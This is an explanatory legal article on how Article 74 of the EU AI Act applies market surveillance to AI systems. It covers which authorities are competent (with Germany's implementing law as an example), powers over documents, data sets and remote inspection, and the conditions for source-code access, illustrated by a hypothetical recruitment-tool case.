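# How Article 74 of the EU AI Act applies market surveillance to AI systems

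## What market surveillance is and which authority applies it to AI

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The Act bans some uses of AI, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, and imposes transparency duties on certain other systems, such as those that generate images or text. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and Article 74 gives them the powers to do it. The EU's legislators extended the system that authorities already use to check toys, radios and medical devices, rather than creating a new inspectorate for AI.

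Most products reach European shops without approval from a public body. The manufacturer works out which rules apply, tests the product (in some cases with an independent testing body), compiles technical documentation and signs a declaration that the product complies. In market surveillance, authorities select products already on the market, check them against the rules, and act against those that fail. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), known as the Market Surveillance Regulation, governs this work and has applied since July 2021. There is little case law on the Regulation. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou (2025), in *Article 74. Market surveillance and control of AI systems*, a chapter of a legal commentary on the Act, found that no national court had yet referred a question about it to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

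The provider of a high-risk AI system is likewise responsible for showing that it complies. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. A system can be high-risk because it has a sensitive use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring, education or policing. It can also be high-risk because it is a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, if the product needs an independent conformity assessment.

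### Two substitutions

Article 74(1) of the AI Act applies the Market Surveillance Regulation to every AI system that the Act covers, according to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 74*. Authorities must read the regulation's references to an "economic operator" as covering every operator under the AI Act, and its references to a "product" as covering AI systems.

The older definition of an economic operator covers manufacturers, importers, distributors and others with duties in making or supplying goods, but it leaves out most people who only use a product. That would be a serious gap for AI, because much of what can go wrong depends on how a system is used. For example, an employer might buy software for ranking job applicants and let it reject people without human review. The employer did not make or sell the software, but it is a deployer under the AI Act, meaning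 a professional user of the system, and the substitution brings it within the authorities' reach.

"Product" needed the same treatment because the Market Surveillance Regulation defines recall, withdrawal and risk, but not "product", and its vocabulary comes from physical goods, with terms such as samples, packaging, warehousing and means of transport. A company whose system runs on its own servers could have argued that it sells a service, so the regulation does not apply to it. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou read Article 74(1)(b) as ruling out that argument.

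Article 4 of the Market Surveillance Regulation obliges a responsible operator in the EU to keep documentation available, report risks, cooperate on corrections and put its contact details on or with the product. Article 4(5) limits these duties to products under twenty named laws, including those on toys, batteries and radio equipment, and the AI Act is not one of them. The commentary also treats the duties as binding on all operators under the AI Act, which the regulation does not support. Reading "AI system" for "product" adds no law to the list. An AI-enabled toy therefore comes under Article 4 because it is a toy, while a recruitment tool sold purely as software does not. The tool's operators still have the general duty in Article 7 to cooperate on removing or reducing risks, which is not limited to listed laws, and any duties the AI Act itself imposes on them.

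### From a first check to a recall

Authorities cannot examine every product on the market, so Article 11 of the Market Surveillance Regulation requires them to choose what to check according to risk. They weigh the hazards and breaches associated with a type of product, the activities under the operator's control, the operator's past record, risk profiles from the bodies that control imports, and complaints or press reports. They check documents and, where appropriate, inspect products physically or test them in a laboratory. If the operator presents a test report or certificate from an accredited body, the authority must take due account of it but need not treat it as conclusive.

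A check that raises doubts can lead to an investigation. Article 14 lists the minimum powers that each state must give its authorities, including demanding documents and carrying out unannounced inspections. Authorities must use these powers in proportion to the harm. Under Article 14(3), states may let an authority use a power on its own, or require it to act through another public body or apply to a court. The same inspection might therefore need a judge's approval in some countries but not in others.

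Before taking any measure, including an order to fix a fault or a ban, the authority must hear the operator. Article 18 sets a minimum of 10 working days for this. The authority must give the exact grounds for its decision and inform the operator of the available remedies and their time limits. In urgent cases it may act first, but must then hear the operator as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

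Under Article 16, the authority acts if a product, used as intended or in a foreseeable way, is liable to compromise users' health or safety, or if it breaks the applicable law. It first requires the operator to take corrective action within a set period, such as bringing the product into compliance, adding warnings, taking it off the market or "rendering it inoperable". If the operator does nothing or the problem persists, the authority must ensure that the product is restricted, prohibited, withdrawn or recalled, and must inform the public, the Commission and the other member states. Authorities in those states then presume that the product is non-compliant unless their own investigation shows otherwise. For software on sale in 27 countries at once, that presumption may matter more than the original order.

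Some of this does not fit AI well. A recall is defined as a measure to get back a product that users already have, but users of a hosted AI system have nothing to return. The natural equivalent would be to disable the system or restrict access to it.

The sequence is also only the general rule, because more specific provisions with the same objective take precedence over the Market Surveillance Regulation. Articles 79 to 83 of the AI Act contain such provisions, including a national procedure for AI systems that present a risk and another for compliant systems that still present a risk. Article 74(4) adds an exception for AI related to products under Section A of Annex I. If the product law already has a procedure with the same objective and an equivalent level of protection, authorities use that procedure instead of Articles 79 to 83. A fault in the AI component of a medical device could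 therefore be handled entirely under medical-device law. Article 74(4) does not specify who decides whether a procedure is equivalent, so in practice the authority handling the case will have to decide.

### Who is competent

The AI Act creates no single AI regulator. Competence depends on what the system is for, who provides it and sometimes who uses it.

| AI system | Competent authority | Exceptions and options |
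|---|---|---|
| High-risk system related to a product under Section A of Annex I, such as a medical device (Article 74(3)) | The authority that already supervises that product | A state may choose another authority if it ensures coordination |
| High-risk system that a regulated financial institution markets or uses in direct connection with its financial services (Article 74(6) and (7)) | The national financial supervisor | A state may choose another authority if it ensures coordination |
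| High-risk biometric system used for law enforcement, borders, justice or democracy, and the other high-risk systems in those fields (Article 74(8)) | A data protection authority, or another body appointed under the same conditions | Supervision must not interfere with courts acting as courts |
| System within the Act's scope at an EU institution, body, office or agency (Article 74(9)) | The European Data Protection Supervisor | The Court of Justice acting as a court |
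| System built on the same provider's own general-purpose model, or forming part of a very large online platform or search engine (Article 75(1)) | The AI Office | Several exceptions for systems built on the provider's own model |
| Any other system | The authority that the state designates | |

The entry for the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, has applied in its present form only since July 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), rewrote Article 75 but left Article 74 unchanged. Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 75*, the AI Office has exclusive competence over AI systems based on a general-purpose AI model (one that can perform many distinct tasks) if the same company or group developed both the model and the system. For example, the AI Office supervises a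 firm that sells an assistant built on its own model, while a national authority supervises a start-up that sells a near-identical assistant built on a licensed model, unless that assistant is part of a very large platform.

The AI Office's exclusive competence covers a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group. If a hospital uses the first firm's assistant, the AI Office supervises the firm and a national authority supervises the hospital. A national authority that suspects the firm of an infringement can send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. The AI Office must notify the national authority before it bans or withdraws a system from that authority's market.

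Systems built on a provider's own model stay under national authorities if they relate to Annex I products, critical infrastructure or the administration of justice. A further exception, for systems provided by law enforcement authorities, border authorities and financial institutions, is badly drafted. It applies only "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)", but that paragraph concerns only financial institutions, while police and border systems come under Article 74(8). Read literally, the exception would cover almost none of the systems provided by the police and border authorities it names. The recital explains the exceptions by the need to respect sectoral supervision, which suggests that the legislators meant to exempt those systems too.

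The Omnibus also moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to high-risk AI related to Section B products, and Article 74 is not one of them. AI safety components in industrial machines will instead have to meet requirements under the Machinery Regulation, which the Commission must supplement with rules that apply by 2 August 2028.

### What counts as a "direct connection"

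Banks and insurers also use AI for purposes other than financial services, but Article 74(6) puts the financial supervisor in charge of only those high-risk systems that are in "direct connection" with a financial service. The Act does not define this phrase, and Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou set out a broad and a narrow reading. The broad reading follows Recital 158, which refers simply to AI systems that supervised financial institutions provide or use, and would cover those systems whatever their purpose. The narrow reading follows the wording of the article itself, which refers to the activity as well as the institution, and would exclude software for building maintenance or for cooling the server room.

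In 2026, Germany's legislature debated which AI systems the financial supervisor should oversee. The government's bill gave BaFin, the federal financial supervisor, responsibility for AI systems directly connected with regulated financial activity. The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the federal states, wanted the word "direct" deleted. In its opinion, printed in the Bundestag's *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung* (2026), it accepts that assessing a customer's creditworthiness is clearly covered. It finds the position unclear for AI used in controlling, risk management and personnel, although recital 158 gives risk management and internal governance as reasons for involving the financial supervisor. It also warned that banks and their supervisors would constantly have to ask whether each system's connection is direct. The BVR, the association of German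 cooperative banks, welcomed BaFin's role but objected to the split for much the same reason.

The legislature kept the word "direct". That is probably the right reading of Article 74(6), since a recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override its words. But the Bundesrat's objection was more practical than textual, and Article 74 would not obviously have prevented what it wanted, because a state can choose the authority for most other systems and Germany could have chosen BaFin. As the law stands, a German bank that uses AI to score borrowers and rank job applicants should expect BaFin to oversee the scoring and the general AI authority to oversee the ranking.

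### Expertise against fragmentation: the German case

The case for dividing the work this way is that existing authorities already have the expertise. An authority that has inspected medical devices for years knows how they fail, while a new AI agency would have to learn this or ask that authority. Companies also avoid having two supervisors for one product. Bundesnetzagentur (2026), the German regulator for telecoms, energy and other networks, defends the national arrangement on these grounds and adds that companies keep their existing contacts.

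Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou acknowledge the intention but doubt it will be achieved. They expect it to be "quite a puzzle" to work out which authority supervises which system, and they find the rules on cooperation too vague to help. Article 74(10) requires states to "facilitate coordination" between AI authorities and other relevant bodies but does not specify how. Article 74(11) lets authorities and the Commission propose joint investigations of high-risk systems that present a serious risk in two or more states. The reporting duties are more concrete. Authorities report each year to the Commission on prohibited practices and the measures they took, and they pass anything of interest for competition law to the Commission and the competition authorities. Supervisors of certain banks should alert the European Central Bank to findings relevant to its own supervision. None of these provisions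 resolves a dispute over which authority is competent. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou also question whether data protection authorities, already struggling with their existing caseload, can take on AI without more money, and they cite legal scholar Lilian Edwards's concern that product-safety bodies may take too simple a view of how AI works.

Germany, for example, divides market surveillance of AI among several authorities. Its implementing law, the KI-MIG (*Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), has been in force since 29 July 2026. The Bundesnetzagentur is the market surveillance authority wherever the law names no other. Existing product authorities remain responsible for AI related to their products, and BaFin is responsible for the financial systems described above, across 25 categories of supervised firm. Authorities of the federal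 states supervise AI used by the states' own public bodies and AI that media companies use for journalism or advertising.

Germany gave market surveillance of AI used in policing, borders, justice and elections to a three-member chamber it set up inside the Bundesnetzagentur, rather than to its data protection authorities. The chamber consists of the agency's president and vice-presidents, takes no instructions and reports yearly to parliament. Article 74(8) allows a body other than a data protection authority only under the conditions for independent supervisors in Articles 41 to 44 of Directive 2016/680, the EU's data protection law for police and criminal justice. According to the Bundestag document, the Bundesrat doubted that a chamber staffed from the agency's own leadership meets these conditions, and warned that the Commission might bring infringement proceedings. The final law kept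 the chamber's composition.

If the Bundesnetzagentur suspects that a federal tax authority's AI breaks the Act, it may use its enforcement powers only with the agreement of the Federal Ministry of Finance. If the two do not agree within a set period, the case passes to the ministry. This is hard to reconcile with the duty in Article 11(2) of the Market Surveillance Regulation to act independently and impartially, because the ministry has an interest in the outcome for its own tax administration.

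The Bundesrat had asked for the Bundesnetzagentur to supervise AI in products as well, using the option in Article 74(3). It argued that parallel federal and state teams would compete for the same few specialists and might reach different results. It gave the example of tax software that one state develops and all the others use, which up to 16 authorities could end up assessing separately. The law instead provides for a coordination centre at the Bundesnetzagentur, which lends expertise on request and works towards uniform answers to shared legal questions but has no power to overrule another authority. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, the states may also delegate their supervision to it, so supervision may still become more centralised.

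### What authorities can enforce now

Article 74 has applied since 2 August 2026. Since then, authorities have been able to check compliance and penalise breaches, as the industry association Bitkom noted in *Ab Sonntag greifen weitere Regeln des AI Acts* (2026). But the rules that Article 74 was mainly written to enforce do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed the classification of systems as high-risk, and the requirements for those systems, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for systems linked to Annex I products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date will be covered only if their design changes significantly after it. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

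In the meantime, the bans in Article 5 and the transparency duties in Article 50 are enforceable. The bans have applied since February 2025, and since 2 December 2026 they have also covered AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks these newer bans if such output is the system's purpose, or if it is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks adequate safeguards. Under Article 50, providers whose generative systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the duty to mark synthetic content.

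Recital 156 of the Act states that authorities can also act against AI systems that present a risk, whether or not they are high-risk. The Market Surveillance Regulation defines a product that presents a risk as one that could harm health, safety or other protected public interests beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its intended purpose. An authority could use this power today against a dangerous system in an Annex III field, but it would have to show that the system is dangerous. It could not rely only on missing risk management or poor training data, because the duties on those matters are not yet binding.

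The delay also affects which authority is responsible. Article 74(3), (6) and (8) assign authorities only for high-risk systems, and no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. Until then, each state can largely choose who enforces the bans and the transparency duties, except for systems that fall to the AI Office or the European Data Protection Supervisor. Germany's law covers the interval by making BaFin and the product authorities responsible for all AI systems in their fields, high-risk or not. The Bundesrat had objected to this as well, because product inspectors in the federal states would have to enforce the Article 5 bans and would first need to build up the expertise.

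## How an authority obtains documents, data sets and remote access

*Good Practice for Market Surveillance* (2025), a guide by the EU's network of product authorities, describes how an investigation usually proceeds. The authority chooses a product, takes a sample where that helps, identifies the responsible company and asks it for documents. It checks that the documents are in order before it assesses the product technically. The guide covers non-food products in general, but this order also suits AI, because the documents help an authority decide what to test.

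### Documents and data from any operator

Under Article 14(4)(a) of the Market Surveillance Regulation, an authority can require an operator to supply relevant documents, technical specifications, data and information on a product's compliance and technical aspects, and can take copies. This applies regardless of format or place of storage, so a provider cannot refuse because the files are on a server outside the EU. The authority can also require access to embedded software, as far as it needs that access to assess compliance.

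Because Article 74(1) broadens the range of operators covered, the authority can send the same demand to a company that only uses the system. An employer, for example, may hold records that the developer never sees, such as how often its recruiters overruled the software. The regulation also lets authorities ask about the supply chain and about other models with the same technical characteristics, which for software could mean other products running on the same engine. Article 14(5) of the regulation allows authorities to use any document, statement or intelligence as evidence, whatever its form.

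These general powers apply whether or not a system is high-risk, which matters until December 2027, when the first high-risk rules start to apply. It is less clear whether "data" in Article 14(4)(a) covers an entire training set. A provider could argue that the legislators would not have written a separate rule on data sets for high-risk systems if the general power already covered them. But that rule applies "without prejudice" to the general powers, and training data can be relevant to other parts of the Act. One example is the new ban on systems that generate intimate images without consent. Under the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the ban can depend on whether a system's "design, training, architecture" and other features make such output foreseeable. An authority can hardly assess that without asking what the developer trained the system on.

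Article 21 of the AI Act also places a duty on providers of high-risk systems. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), a paper on AI in human resources, summarises it as a duty to supply the information and documentation that demonstrate conformity, and to give access to the system's automatically generated logs.

### Full access to the data behind a high-risk system

Article 74(12) requires providers of high-risk systems to give authorities "full access" to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data sets used in development. Developers use training data to teach a model, validation data to tune it and testing data to measure how well the finished system works. An authority can check a provider's performance figures by recalculating them from the testing data.

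An authority gets access only "where relevant" and "limited to what is necessary" for its tasks. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou point out that neither the article nor any recital explains when access meets these conditions. An authority checking whether a credit-scoring system is less accurate for older people clearly needs the testing data, and probably the age distribution of the training data, but it would struggle to justify copying every customer record the bank ever used. In less clear cases, the authority decides first, and a provider that disagrees has to use the remedies in national law.

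Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou suggest that the qualifiers may simply repeat the risk-based approach of the Market Surveillance Regulation. They see a problem with this because bodies that protect fundamental rights do not usually allocate their supervision by risk. In their view, any risk assessment must consider possible interference with those rights.

The phrases "where appropriate" and "subject to security safeguards" qualify only access through an application programming interface (API, which lets one program query another) or other remote tools. A provider worried about leaks can therefore argue that inspectors should read the data on its premises, but it cannot refuse access altogether. The text does not settle who chooses the method of access, designs the safeguards or pays for the interface.

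An authority can have access to the data without having access to the system. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) observes that regulators will not always get full access to a model or be able to study its responses to new data. The observation holds, although the paper cites Article 74(13) and the right to data sets is in Article 74(12). Common methods for explaining an AI decision make small changes to the input and measure how the output changes. Two of the best known are SHAP and LIME. By default, SHAP needs 500 extra queries for each decision it explains, and LIME needs 5,000.

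Rawal and colleagues propose a method that an authority could use with only a data set and the system's stored outputs, without making new queries. It estimates how much each fact about a case helps to predict the system's decision. These can include facts that the system never received, such as an applicant's sex. In a test on predicted court rulings, the passages it marked as important matched human annotations slightly better than SHAP's did (0.77 against 0.74), while random marking scored 0.47. A fact that helps to predict a decision may not have caused it.

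Authorities without such skills can ask for help from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts set up under the Act. The European Union's *Article 14 Requests for support by market surveillance authorities* (2025) requires them to show that the help is necessary and proportionate. The AI Office must process a complete request within two weeks, taking into account the panel's capacity. If it agrees, the Commission appoints a rapporteur and two contributors.

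### Inspecting a system "remotely"

Article 74(5) of the AI Act allows authorities to use two powers in the Market Surveillance Regulation "remotely, as appropriate". Point (d) of Article 14(4) of that Regulation lets them carry out unannounced on-site inspections and physical checks of products. Point (j) lets them acquire samples, if need be under a cover identity, inspect them and reverse-engineer them.

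Sampling is easy to apply to a system that runs on its provider's servers. The authority opens a customer account under a cover identity, sends test inputs and records the outputs. The cover identity matters because a provider that knew which account belonged to the inspector could treat it differently. Reverse-engineering would mean working out from many such tests how the outputs depend on the inputs.

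In a remote "on-site" inspection, the provider's staff might run tests on a shared screen while the inspector chooses the inputs, or the provider might give the inspector a login to a test environment. Both need the provider's cooperation, because an inspector can turn up at an office unannounced but cannot log in to a private server without credentials, and Article 74(5) does not authorise breaking in. A remote inspection without notice would in practice be a demand for immediate access, and the article sets no deadline for meeting it.

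"Remotely" seems more likely to describe a technical method of inspection than an authority's location. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou consider the geographical meaning. The word seems to them to indicate that an authority need not be in the same country as the operator, but they find this difficult to confirm because neither the text nor the recitals explain it. Article 22 of the Market Surveillance Regulation already lets an authority get information from another member state by sending a reasoned request to its counterpart there, which has up to 30 days to reply. That procedure would have little purpose if every authority could inspect across borders. The Omnibus also treats remoteness as a method of inspecting, since it lets the AI Office carry out "remote or on-site inspections" and cites Article 74(5) as one legal basis.

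Article 74(5) leaves out point (e), the power to enter business premises and obtain evidence there. National authorities still have that power, but they can exercise it only in person.

### When another company made the model

Many providers build their systems on someone else's general-purpose model, so they may not know why, for example, their tool favours certain CVs. Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis of the Act, adds that model makers must give the companies building on their models the information those companies need to comply. It argues that this duty may oblige model makers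 to assess some risks of bias themselves.

If an authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model, it can ask the AI Office for that information under Article 75(3). It must first have made "all appropriate efforts" to get the information, and its request must give reasons. The AI Office then has up to 30 days to supply any information it considers relevant to whether the system complies.

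That wording lets the AI Office, not the authority running the case, choose the material. According to the European Commission's text, the mutual assistance procedure of the Market Surveillance Regulation also applies, with the necessary changes. That procedure lets the body receiving a request refuse if the applicant has not shown that it needs the information, or if complying would substantially impair the body's own work. Those grounds for refusal fit poorly with Article 75(3), under which access to the information "shall be enforced". Thirty days is also short if the AI Office still has to get the material from a reluctant company.

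It is unclear whether an authority can obtain the model's original training data. That data could count as "used for the development" of the system built on the model, which would bring it under Article 74(12). But the duty to grant access under that provision falls on the system's provider, who cannot hand over data it never had. Article 75(3) lets an authority seek information about the model but does not mention the model's data sets.

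### How the AI Office investigates

The AI Office has the same basic powers over the systems it supervises, but the Omnibus gave it a more detailed procedure. Under Article 75a it can ask for documents and data by simple request or by decision. A company may ignore a simple request, but any answer it gives must be correct and not misleading. A decision is binding, and the company can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union to review it. In both cases the AI Office must state the legal basis, the purpose, the information it wants and the deadline.

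During an inspection, its officials may enter premises in the EU, examine and copy records, question staff, record their answers and seal rooms or files. If a company obstructs the officials, the national authority must help, calling in the police where appropriate. Where national law requires a judge's authorisation, the judge checks that the coercive measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not review whether the inspection is necessary.

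Article 75a(6) gives the AI Office two powers that the minimum list for national authorities in Article 14(4) does not expressly include. The AI Office can order a company to give access to its AI system and explain it, which closes the gap that Rawal and colleagues identified. It can also order a company to retain data and documents. National law may grant similar powers, since Article 14(4) only sets a minimum.

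The AI Office can impose periodic penalty payments under Article 75c to enforce compliance. It can use them, for example, against a company that defies an information request made by decision, but not against one that ignores a simple request. The cap for each day of delay is 5% of the company's "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover" in the previous financial year. The sensible reading is that "average daily" applies to both income and turnover. A company with an annual turnover of €730 million averages €2 million a day, so it would face at most €100,000 for each day of delay. If the cap were 5% of the full annual turnover, it would be €36.5 million a day, which could hardly count as proportionate.

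The AI Office has already sent a "simple request for information" to makers of general-purpose models, but not under Article 74, because the Act has a separate power to request information from these companies, set out in the European Commission's *Article 91*. Mätzler (2026), a lawyer whose firm represents model companies, dates the requests to 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) puts the number of recipients at more than 30. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

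### An invented example: the recruitment tool

In a hypothetical case, a software company launches a tool in January 2028 to read job applications and select candidates for interview. The tool runs on a general-purpose model made by another company, so a national authority supervises it. A rejected applicant complains that the tool disadvantages women. The authority opens an investigation and sends requests.

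| Who receives the request | What the authority asks for | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's provider | Technical documentation, the testing data set, the calculations behind the reported selection rates, a record of versions, and logs | Article 74(12) and Article 21 of the AI Act; Article 14(4)(a) of the Market Surveillance Regulation |
| An employer using the tool | Its settings, its actual selections and any human review | Article 14(4)(a) |
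| The AI Office, if the provider and the model's maker do not supply it | Changes to the model and any tests of it for bias | Article 75(3) |

According to the documentation, the tool selects women and men at nearly equal rates. To check this, the authority needs to run the tool as well as see the data. It uses its power to inspect samples remotely to get an account, then runs the tool on the provider's own testing data, which contains applications from 400 women and 600 men. The tool selects 120 of the women (30%) and 270 of the men (45%), so a woman in this data set is two-thirds as likely as a man to get an interview.

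Chance is a poor explanation for a gap this large. If the applications are a random sample of the people the tool will assess, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 9 to 21 percentage points. The authority also could not reproduce the provider's figures with the version it tested, which is enough reason to demand an explanation. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases likely to lead to prohibited discrimination, and must disclose how performance varies between relevant groups.

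This result could arise even if the tool treats equally qualified women and men the same. Suppose the data set covers two vacancies, and the tool selects 60% of applicants for the first and 20% for the second, regardless of sex. If 100 women and 375 men apply for the first job, the tool selects 60 women and 225 men. If 300 women and 225 men apply for the second, it selects 60 women and 45 men. The totals are again 120 women and 270 men. The authority therefore has to compare applicants for the same job with similar qualifications before it draws conclusions about discrimination. The AI Act itself sets no ratio below which a tool fails.

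The result also does not prove that the provider lied. The provider may have tested an earlier version, used a different cut-off score or measured a different group of applicants, or the model's maker may have updated the model since. The test cannot identify the cause, which could be the underlying model, the provider's own training data or the way the tool converts scores into selections. There is some reason to look at the model, since *Regulating AI Agents* cites research in which CV screening with language models disadvantaged candidates by sex and race. The version records would show whether the model changed between the two tests. The employer's records would show whether the same gap appears among real applicants and whether recruiters correct it.

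### Deleted data and incomplete answers

The authority in the example was lucky that the testing data still existed. During the drafting of the Act, Ebers and colleagues, specialists in AI law, objected that access to data sets could prove "unworkable" because providers might no longer have them. They added that forcing providers to keep the data could conflict with data minimisation, the principle in EU data protection law that organisations should hold no more personal data than their purpose requires. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou, who report the objection, note that legislators did not take it up in the final text.

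The Act does not clearly require providers to keep their data sets. Article 18 requires them to keep the technical documentation, the quality management records and certain other papers for ten years after the system goes on the market, but *Designing for Ethical AI* does not include data sets in its summary of that list. A provider that deleted its data before anyone asked for it can therefore argue that it broke no rule, but it would still have to demonstrate compliance. The technical documentation must be detailed enough for an authority to assess the system against the requirements, including those on data. A statement that the selection rates were equal would be weak evidence if nobody could check it.

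Providers can often manage the conflict with data minimisation. A provider can usually justify keeping a testing set more easily than an entire training set, because the testing set is smaller and is needed to test later versions. The provider can also replace names with codes. Sensitive data is harder to keep. Article 4a of the AI Act allows providers to use data on ethnic origin, health and other specially protected characteristics to detect and correct bias, where no other data will do. They must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Sex is not one of the specially protected characteristics, so Article 4a would not have forced the provider in the example to delete it. If the complaint had concerned ethnic origin, the provider might have lawfully deleted the labels needed to repeat the test.

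While the sensitive data still exists, Article 4a also forbids access to it "by other parties". Read literally, this could exclude the authority, even though Article 74(12) grants it full access. The legislators probably meant to stop providers from sharing the data, not to block supervision, but the text contains no exception for authorities. A cautious authority could have the provider run the analysis under supervision and hand over only the totals.

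The AI Office's retention orders can prevent deletion during an investigation but cannot recover lost data. A national authority without such an order should take copies early, as it has the right to do.

The Omnibus is inconsistent about whether a company can be fined for an incomplete answer to a simple request from the AI Office. Article 75a(3) requires the AI Office to warn of fines for "incorrect or misleading" replies to simple requests, and adds "incomplete" replies only for decisions. Article 75c(4) makes incomplete information punishable in reply to any request. It would be odd to fine a company for answering partially when it could lawfully have refused to answer, unless the omission made the rest misleading. The AI Office can avoid the dispute by repeating its request as a decision. National authorities do not have to distinguish between simple requests and decisions. The best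 protection against a selective answer is usually another source. The tool's provider may leave an unfavourable test out of its reply, but it does not control the logs held by the employers who use the tool.

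## When an authority may see the source code

Documents, data sets and tests should be enough for most investigations. When they are not, Article 74(13) of the AI Act lets an authority see a system's source code, the instructions programmers write to make software work.

### The conditions

In the European Commission's consolidated text, the test has four parts, which an authority can take in order:

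1. The system is high-risk.
2. The authority makes a reasoned request.
3. It needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Chapter III, Section 2 requirements, which cover matters such as risk management, data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy.
4. Testing, auditing and verification based on the provider's data and documentation "have been exhausted or proved insufficient".

Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou stress that the third and fourth parts must both hold. Even if tests have failed, an authority may not see the code unless reading it would help to assess a requirement. The authority also may not skip the tests because it expects to find the answer in the code.

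The fourth part requires that other checks have been "exhausted or proved insufficient", and the "or" helps authorities. If they had to exhaust every method, a provider could always suggest one more. Because "proved insufficient" is enough, an authority can stop once its checks have failed to answer the question, although it needs evidence that they failed and cannot simply predict failure. This part should be easy to satisfy if the provider has deleted its testing data.

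The two conditions are in some tension. An authority whose tests clearly show a breach can order a correction without seeing the source code. Access is most useful when tests reveal a problem but do not establish whether or how the system breaks a requirement.

The third part refers only to the Section 2 requirements, so an authority cannot use Article 74(13) to investigate a breach of the Article 5 bans or the Article 50 transparency duties. The paragraph also does not specify who must hand over the code, whereas Article 74(12) requires providers to give access to data sets. Read literally, Article 74(13) would let an authority request the code from a contractor that wrote the software.

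A binding demand for code is probably a "measure, decision or order" under Article 18 of the Market Surveillance Regulation. If so, the authority must follow the usual rules on giving reasons and hearing the company first. The Parliament wanted the AI Act to confirm that Article 18 applied to requests for data and models. The final text does not, but Article 74(1) applies the whole regulation to AI systems.

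Authorities have almost no grounds to use this power yet. The high-risk classification and the Section 2 requirements do not apply before December 2027, so no authority can yet need source code to assess conformity with them. This is an inference from the wording of Article 74, which does not address the period before that date.

### Two requests for the recruitment tool's code

In the hypothetical recruitment case, the authority found a gap between women and men that it could not yet explain. That alone does not justify a request for source code, because the authority still has to compare similar applicants and check the version records for changes to the model.

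Suppose it does all this, the model has not changed, and a gap remains. The provider explains that the tool has an optional setting that favours recent work experience, which disadvantages people returning from parental leave. The authority switches the setting off and repeats the test, but the gap barely changes. Either the model itself gives these applicants lower scores, or the provider's code keeps applying the setting after the user has switched it off. The authority cannot tell which from the logs, because they record only final selections. It asks for a test version that displays the scores, and the provider refuses.

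| Part of the request | Likely to meet the test | Likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The module that turns the model's scores into selections, in the version tested | All code for the tool, including every earlier version |
| Requirement | Whether the provider examined the tool for bias as it actually runs, and whether the documentation describes the setting correctly (Articles 10 and 11) | "Compliance with the AI Act" |
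| Why the authority needs it | Only the code can now show whether the setting still works when switched off | The tool is opaque and its results are worrying |
| Earlier checks | The matched comparison, the repeated test, the version records, the logs and the refused test version | One test on the provider's data |
| Handling | Two named inspectors read the module at the provider's office | The provider sends a complete copy |

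The second request would probably fail, although an inspector who has just found a large gap between women and men might well want to write it. In it, the inspector neither names a requirement that the code would help to assess nor explains why other checks cannot answer the question. Article 74(13) sets no rules for how inspectors handle the code, but careful handling makes it easier to show that the request is proportionate.

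The provider's best reply to the first request would be to offer the test version after all. If that version displays the scores, the authority can get its answer without seeing the code.

If the inspectors read the module, they may find that the switch changes what the user sees but not the calculation. In that case the documentation is wrong, and the authority can require the provider to correct both the documentation and the tool. If the code handles the setting properly, the gap probably comes from the model, and the inspectors will not be able to learn from the provider's code how the model scores people.

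### Are model weights source code?

A model's behaviour depends largely on its weights, the numbers it learns during training. Programmers do not write the weights, so in ordinary usage they are not source code. A large model has billions of them, and reading them one by one reveals very little.

The drafting history also supports this conclusion. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 gave authorities access to "the source code of the AI system" if they needed it to assess conformity and gave reasons for their request. The Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), a compromise text that the French presidency drafted, kept "source code" and added the two cumulative conditions in almost their present form.

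In June 2023, the European Parliament voted to replace "source code" with "the training and trained models of the AI system, including its relevant model parameters". Parameters include weights, so authorities would have been able to see more, but only after exhausting all other reasonable methods and finding them insufficient. Knowledge Ecology International's *New EU AI legislation* reproduces amendments showing that the Parliament wanted a similar rule for notified bodies, which assess some systems before they go on sale. For market surveillance authorities, the final Act followed the Council's wording on both what they may see and when. The legislators therefore had a text that named parameters and did not adopt it, although this does not prove that they meant to exclude weights.

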